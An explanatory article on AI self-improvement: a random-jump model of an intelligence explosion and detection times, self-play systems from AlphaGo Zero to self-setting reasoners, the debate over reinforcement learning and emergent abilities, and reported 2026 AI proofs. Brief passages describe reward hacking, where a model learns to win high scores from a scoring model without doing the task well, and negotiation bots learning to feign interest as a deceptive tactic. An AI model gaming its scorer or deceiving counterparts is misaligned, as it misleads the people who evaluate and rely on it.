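In their model, AI ability stays the same until somebody, or some machine, finds an improvement, which multiplies it by 1 + h. For a 10 per cent improvement, h is 0.1. The wait for the next improvement is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter, but it gets shorter on average as ability rises. If improvements arrive at an average rate of q₀ a month to begin with, then after n of them the rate is

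q₀(1 + h)^(εn)

where ε (epsilon) is p − 1, the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1.

For illustration, Li and colleagues set ε at 0.39 and the initial growth rate at 0.154 a month, which corresponds to doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. (Chan and colleagues' numbers give 19 months if the whole first doubling takes 4.5 months. Here growth speeds up during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9.)

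If random improvements add 10 per cent each, they initially arrive at a rate of 0.154/ln 1.1, or about 1.6 a month. The first wait averages 0.619 months, and each later wait is on average 3.65 per cent shorter than the one before. The average waits add up to 0.619/0.0365, or 17.0 months, but the date varies from one run of the model to another, and it varies much more if progress comes in a few large steps.

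| Size of each improvement | Average date (months) | Range containing 90% of dates | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time to detect it (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 |

As the date approaches, the uncertainty in the forecast shrinks only in proportion to the time left to respond. Each improvement speeds up all the later ones by the same factor, so the relative spread of the time remaining stays the same. With 10 per cent improvements, the 90 per cent range runs from about 21 per cent below the average to 24 per cent above it. When an average of one month is left, the range is still about 24 to 38 days.

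This matters for any preparation that takes a fixed time. Suppose each improvement doubles ability, and a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Their illustration begins with an average doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

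### How long acceleration takes to detect

Ord showed that a few years of data can't reveal whether a curve will ever reach infinity. Li and colleagues ask an easier question, how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing real acceleration. For small improvements, the number that the observer must see is roughly

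n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the standard value for a 5 per cent error, and ℓ is ε ln(1 + h), which measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. The gap between the two hypotheses widens with every improvement, so the evidence grows roughly as ℓ²n³. An observer needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

For improvements of 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The first part of the formula is 3.19 and the second is 8.98. Multiplying them gives 28.6, or 29 improvements, which take 11.2 months on average. The formula is an approximation. Li and colleagues computed the exact minimum as 30 improvements and 11.4 months, which leaves an average of 5.6 months. After those 30 improvements, AI ability has risen about 17-fold, and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start.

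Real observers would lack the advantages of the imaginary one, who knows the initial rate, knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Li and colleagues suggest, without having proved it, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or about 45, which would take nearly 14 of the 17 months. Real improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

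However, real observers can look at more than the timing of discoveries. They can also examine how much of the research AI is doing or test whether it makes researchers faster, which might reveal a feedback loop before the timing data do.

### An infinite average wait

In this model, the explosion happens if and only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and chance affects only the date. Nobody knows r precisely, and this uncertainty has an odd effect on the forecast when r is close to 1.

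In the smooth equation, the wait is inversely proportional to ε. If ε is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.39, the wait has a one in ten chance of exceeding 14 years (ε below 0.039) and a one in a hundred chance of exceeding 139 years (ε below 0.0039). Each tenfold range of waits is ten times less likely than the one before it, but its waits are ten times longer, so every range adds the same amount to the average, about 3.2 years. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come eventually.

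Even when the average wait is infinite, a long wait may be unlikely. Li and colleagues give an example in which r probably lies between about 0.7 and 2.1, and the chance of any explosion is 74 per cent. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. A median or a set of probabilities is therefore much more informative than an average date.

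Li and colleagues warn that none of these numbers is a forecast of AI development. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement.

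## Experiments in which AI learns without human examples

A machine that could only copy people would have trouble getting far ahead of them, so arguments for an intelligence explosion assume that machines can learn in some other way. Researchers have built several systems that learn without human examples, but none of them started from scratch, as popular accounts often say AI will do when it teaches itself new skills.

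### What "from scratch" can mean

In *supervised learning*, people supply the right answers. A program might see millions of Go positions, each with the move an expert chose, and learn to predict that move. Pretraining is *self-supervised learning*, because the data already contain the answers. *Reinforcement learning* needs only a score for each attempt. In *self-play*, which usually builds on reinforcement learning, the system also supplies its own opponents or problems.

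A system can learn by self-play without seeing anyone do the task and still depend heavily on what its developers provide. They may give it the rules of a game, a score to aim for, a network design that suits the task, or a program that checks answers. They may also start from a model pretrained on human writing. This gives the system by far the biggest head start, because the model has already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

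### Go, chess and Atari

Self-play is an old idea. *SPADE* (2026) traces it back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after first learning from the games of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, used no human games. It learned by repeating four steps:

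1. A neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability P for each move and a number v, between −1 and 1, for who is likely to win. The weights start out random, so at first these numbers are worthless.
2. Before each move, a search program tries 1,600 continuations. At every position it follows the move with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and shifts to those that turn out well.
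3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. The rules decide the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training shifts the weights to bring v closer to z, and P closer to π, the share of the search that went to each move. The error to reduce is (z − v)² − Σ π log P, plus a small penalty for large weights.

This works because searching ahead finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to choose those moves, and as it improves, the search also gets stronger and finds still better moves for it to learn from.

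AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it later beat that version 100 games to 0. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, a larger network beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89 games to 11. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on expert games. That network predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught one did, but played worse.

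Much of the skill came from search during play. The larger network was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

AlphaZero followed within months. It dropped the remaining features specific to Go, such as using the board's symmetry to multiply the training data, and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training, though it used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

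AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out the position after each move. MuZero (2019) instead learned to predict the consequences of moves. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record across 57 Atari video games. DeepMind still supplied the result of the game and the legal moves in the actual position.

DeepMind later applied the same approach outside games, including to the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. But self-play can leave blind spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mostly by self-play. He slowly surrounded its stones, which a human player would have noticed. Another program had discovered this tactic by playing against KataGo, which had apparently never encountered it in millions of games against itself.

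### Language models that practise without worked solutions

A game of Go always produces a winner, but most tasks people give language models have no such clear result. The exceptions are tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives rewards based on such checks, called "verifiable rewards", as one reason reinforcement learning became central to language models that reason step by step.

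In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a program scored them for a correct final answer and the right format. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

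If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the choices behind the right attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway, so DeepSeek also trained its main product, R1, on several thousand readable examples.

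People still chose the problems R1-Zero trained on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, that sets its own problems and solves them. Each problem concerns a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs the program to check the answer.

The model gets a reward for setting useful problems as well as for solving them. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − s, so a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. But a problem that it never solves earns nothing, which discourages it from setting impossible ones.

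The main version started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-weight model already trained on a large amount of code. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its average across mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier models of this kind, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. Larger starting models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The method seems to amplify abilities a model already has, so the name "absolute zero" is somewhat misleading.

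Researchers have since extended this approach to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for information, and they matched or beat agents trained on human-selected questions. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applied the approach to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. Its 8-billion-weight model, trained without expert-labelled data, outperformed GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion weights. Both papers show that a small model can become very good at a narrow task through practice.

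In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went furthest by starting from random weights and training on no human text. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and a second, the learner, tries to predict their output byte by byte. The generator's reward is high when training on a program's output would change the learner's weights in much the same direction as its recent training did. The researchers had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce that just by adding random bytes. Random bytes get little reward under the chosen method because they don't build on anything the learner has learned.

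They then tested the learner on real text, images and music it had never seen. Its prediction error, L, fell as the amount of computing, C, increased:

L = E + AC^(−α)

Here E is the error that more computing cannot remove, and A and α are constants. The values of α were comparable to those from training directly on real data. That does not make the models equally good, however, since a low α can still mean slow progress. If α were 0.1, halving the error above E would take about a thousand times as much computing.

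The learner could presumably pick up general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but not facts such as the capital of France. People also helped more than the title suggests, because Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards before choosing one and used web text and DNA sequences to tune the training settings.

| System | Starting weights | Source of practice | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
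| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Random | Games against itself | Rules of the game |
| MuZero | Random | Board games against itself, or Atari games | Results and points in the game |
| R1-Zero | Pretrained on human writing | Problems people chose | Known answers and tests |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Pretrained on human writing and code | Problems it sets itself | Running the code |
| Self-play pretraining | Random | Programs from a second network | The learner's own progress |

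### New abilities or sharper old ones

R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable at problems its base model already solved occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

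Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a single attempt. Training raises this to 80 per cent on seven problems in ten and reduces it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves an average of 56 per cent of the problems and the base model 5 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 70 per cent and the base model 99.4 per cent.

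Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover on several mathematics tests. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reported the same pattern in other kinds of reasoning and concluded that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve. If this is generally true, reinforcement learning mostly brings out what was already implicit in human writing, and a loop of self-improvement based on it would eventually stop producing gains.

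One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 23 per cent of the problems right within 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure the trained models did better than the base models, however many attempts were allowed.

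Other experiments suggest that the result depends on how the training is done. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites studies in which longer training, or tasks that combine simpler skills, produced behaviour that the base model did not show even when sampled many times. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised its success rate on school mathematics problems, both with one attempt and with 32. When the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only improved abilities it already had.

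A good explanation for the crossover is that the model learns nothing from the hardest problems, because when every attempt at a problem fails, the advantages are all zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the idea on small models and artificial tasks. Some models could carry out every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning didn't help them. After modest training in combining the steps, the same method brought large gains.

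The distinction between new and sharpened abilities is not always clear. If a problem has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem about 35 per cent of the time. Training has only sharpened its ability to do each step, but in practice the model has gained a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

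### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the best test of how far AI can go when its answers can be checked. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, however long the proof is.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. In August 2026 Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. By October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved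 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that AI had shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. Before that, mathematicians could not rule out zeros at distances from the line arbitrarily close to 1/2.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

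Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, each is a sum of n! products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that let a computer find it in roughly n³ steps. The conjecture says that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of n. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of these operations, where c is a constant. Since n^k is e^(k log n), this eventually exceeds n^k for every k. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

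The amount of human help varied a lot. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have required the expertise of its human guide, Levent Alpöge. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he had steered the work to the right analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude had then "far outpaced" him (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). For VP ≠ VNP, an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while researchers helped with the presentation, according to Faisal (2026), *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that most of the several hundred results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt.

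The models had already learned from a great deal of human mathematics, so they were not starting from scratch. One number theorist told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The companies have disclosed little about how they trained these models, so it is hard to say how much of their skill came from human writing and how much from practice with checked answers. Still, the results are strong evidence that learning from human writing does not limit a model to what people have already worked out.

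### Where no program can check the answer

Even in mathematics, an automatic check covers only part of what people want. In October the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz tried to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. In messages Aaronson published in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but it does not check whether the proof is clear, and it does not check the accompanying prose. Torres describes a paper showing that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof.

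Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no reliable way to check an answer; no program can determine whether a legal strategy is wise or a novel is good. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that methods effective in mathematics and coding struggle in open-ended subjects. Developers can train a second model to score answers, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that such scores are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. For example, if the scoring model gives slightly higher scores to long, confident answers, training will produce more of them, whether or not they are right.

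Some researchers try to train models without an outside check on their answers. *SPADE* describes language models that practise on their own questions and use the majority answer as a guide, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the models that set and solve the problems. These methods can make a model more consistent. But if most of its answers share the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong, and a judge that learns from the same process may not detect the error.

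After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued (quoted in Mowshowitz) that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Much of AI research can be tested in this way, though some of the tests are slow and expensive. It is much harder to test whether a new model will behave safely in situations nobody has thought of.

### Learning from experience after release

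David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think the real world can supply the missing scores. In an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human data will soon do little more to improve the strongest systems, because new theorems and inventions lie beyond what people already know. They expected future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a tutor from exam results.

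Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. The results of autumn 2026 make their case for mathematics look even stronger. Their case for the health assistant is weaker, because health results take months to appear and have many other causes. Heart rate is also only one part of health, so an agent could improve it while neglecting the rest. Silver and Sutton suggested letting users' feedback adjust what the agent aims for, which would help but would make the score depend on human judgement again.

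To learn over months or years, a model would also need its weights to keep changing after release, and they normally stay fixed. A released model can still pick up a task from examples in its input, and an agent can save notes to read later. An employee with excellent notes but no memory of last week could do many jobs well but would struggle with skills that come only from practice.

One obstacle is that new training can damage old skills. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that training a model to imitate worked solutions lowered its scores on general tests by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Cowsik and colleagues dealt with this forgetting by mixing old programs into each new round of practice. Both results suggest the problem is manageable, at least in small models and over short periods.

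Frequent retraining on users' reactions already works for narrow tasks. In September 2025 the makers of the coding tool Cursor described updating their code-completion model several times a day, based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. One resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often. Code completion is an unusually easy case, because programmers clearly accept or reject each suggestion within seconds. A general assistant that changed this often would also be harder to keep safe, because a new version would replace the one that had passed its tests within hours.

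## Skills that appear without being planned

In 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI program had taught itself Bengali. According to the correspondent, Scott Pelley, the program had not been trained on Bengali but "adapted on its own" when someone prompted it in the language. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting it could "translate all of Bengali". The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights.

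Bengali was in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, which lists Bengali as 0.026 per cent of the text. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so the Bengali portion was about 200 million tokens, the equivalent of hundreds of novels.

Google replied that it had never denied this. Its spokesperson said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a stronger claim on stage a year earlier, saying that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

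That was wrong too. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for translations that had been included by accident, such as a scientific abstract printed in two languages. One program labelled the language of each token, and another matched sentences with similar meanings. The search found 826,933 passages in Bengali and 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English sentences. Some of the pairs are probably false matches, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

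To find out whether such pairs matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5 per cent of the training examples. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For a model with 1 billion weights, removing the passages cut the average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. For a model with 8 billion weights, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to depend less on translations in their training data, which partly supports Google. But both models were poor at translating rarer languages such as Bengali with or without these passages, so the experiment can't show how much the 43,046 pairs helped PaLM.

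Most of what a language model can do was not deliberately taught, but it may still have been in the training data, as Bengali was in PaLM's. A model's performance also depends on the prompt. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM for Bengali translations using the English heading "Bengali:", only about two-thirds of its sentences were in Bengali. With the heading in Bengali, 99.5 per cent were. The weights were the same both times, so the better prompt revealed an ability that PaLM already had.

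Newspapers made a similar mistake in 2017, when they reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots for inventing their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quoted The Sun asking whether machines were taking over. In the research behind the story, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then had them bargain with each other for points. The points depended only on the deal, so when both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. The researchers stopped the drift by holding one program fixed and mixing in more human examples because, as Lewis said in a remark repeated by The Independent, they wanted "bots who could talk to people". More interestingly, the programs learned a tactic that nobody had designed, which was to feign interest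 in a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a concession.

### Sharp rises with scale

Researchers call a skill an *emergent ability* when it appears only in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term and collected dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical example, models score no better than chance across a wide range of sizes, then improve sharply beyond some threshold. GPT-3 models, for instance, got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

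In one of their examples, experts misjudged why a model lacked a skill. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the problem was its basic design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM later beat chance with the one-directional design, just by being larger.

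The thresholds vary between model families and over time, however, and better training can lower them. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, had not, though both were more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A technique for teaching models to follow written instructions at first worked only at 68 billion weights, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour at 11 billion.

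### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A model that gets each of L independent steps right with probability p completes the whole task with probability p^L, so a smooth rise in p can look like a sudden jump. The table shows this for a task with 20 steps.

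| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 90 per cent adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds 70. Counting wrong steps would show steady progress throughout.

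Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time will, more often than not, fail every question on a 50-question test, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the skill.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the skill seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

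They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples. Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and multiple choice, which gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest. On a question with four options, if a model splits the remaining probability equally among the wrong ones, its score jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the right option rises from 24 to 26 per cent. Both rules are very common, though, so many of the examples would have involved them anyway.

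Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more cautiously that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property" of larger models. It also acknowledges that steps are not independent. An early mistake can spoil every later step, and a model that checks its work can recover from several mistakes.

Wei and colleagues had already found that small models gave gradually higher probabilities to the right answers on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

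### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain after the scoring changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The curves still stayed flat and then turned upwards.

They also argued that all-or-nothing success is often what people care about. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a company whose network is under attack wants to know whether the attacker will get in, not what share of the attack's steps will succeed. Someone with the right smooth measure might predict the danger, but the change in what the system can do would still be abrupt.

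*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers another reply. It describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. No change in scoring can remove that threshold. However, anyone who knows the minimum number of layers can predict which models will fail, so a sharp jump in ability can be predictable.

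Skills can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. In a 2023 post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model became much better at telling positive from negative opinions partway through its training. Recent work on small models has begun to explain such jumps. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random weights.

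One of the tasks was to continue a list of numbers that had begun to repeat. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it. At smaller sizes, some runs never did, and others learned it at very different times. When a run learned the task, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Later in training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1 per cent of the run. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the sudden rise, because probability is a smooth measure.

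Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to *attention heads*, the parts of a model that set how much each earlier token counts when it predicts the next one. To continue a repeated list, a model needs some heads that attend to the previous token and others that find where the current token appeared before and copy what followed it. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns from just after a jump on a copy of the model saved just before it, the copy recovered most of the skill. This is good evidence that the obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

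Chance also affects comparisons between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that whether a skill improves smoothly or suddenly with size can depend on a model's random starting weights, even under smooth scoring. The sudden cases reflect a gradual change in how the results of many runs are distributed. Suppose that one run in five learns a skill at one size, and three in five learn it at the next. The average across many runs rises steadily, but a company that can afford only one run at each size has a 48 per cent chance of seeing the skill appear suddenly, and an 8 per cent chance of seeing it disappear in the larger model. Leading developers are close to this position because their largest training runs are too expensive to repeat ten times.

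The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes such skills as hard to predict from smaller models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents their suddenness as contested. Both descriptions are fair, because "emergent" covers scoring effects, real thresholds and luck, and a chart of scores against model size does not show which of these caused a jump.

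### Predicting a skill before it appears

Developers can very accurately predict a model's *pretraining loss*, its average error on ordinary text. According to Wei and colleagues, smooth curves relating loss to computing power have held over a more than ten-million-fold range of computing power. It is difficult to predict a particular skill from the loss.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss perform about equally well on other tasks, even if one is larger and another was trained on more data. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain value. Loss is therefore a better guide than size to which skills a model has, but researchers learn the critical value only after some model has passed it.

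Snell and colleagues tried to find that value in advance. They used *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model shows a skill earlier than an ordinary one, and more examples bring it earlier still. Their method had three steps:

1. Take copies of a 3-billion-weight model saved at different points in training, nearly all of them still at chance on the task, and fine-tune each on varying numbers of examples.
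2. Find how the loss at which the skill appears, E, changes with the number of examples, D. The best fit was E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should show the skill without fine-tuning.

They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tasks the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. A difference of 0.1 nats changes the average probability given to the correct next token by about 10 per cent. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues put the threshold about 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. They estimated that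 reaching it would take about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check the estimate against.

On MMLU, the method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation. The limit was 3.9 times on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on the test of common sense. If training computation doubles every nine months, as the performance of leading AI supercomputers does, these limits give only eight to nineteen months of warning. It is much easier to predict how a skill will improve than when it will first appear. For skills that small models already show to some degree, OpenAI has extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in training computation, which would take more than seven years at the same pace.

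Another approach is to look for an early sign inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting weights. He tried to predict when each would learn *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, from when it developed an attention head that looks at the previous token. The models developed this head in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The head typically appeared about 15 per cent of a training run before induction did.

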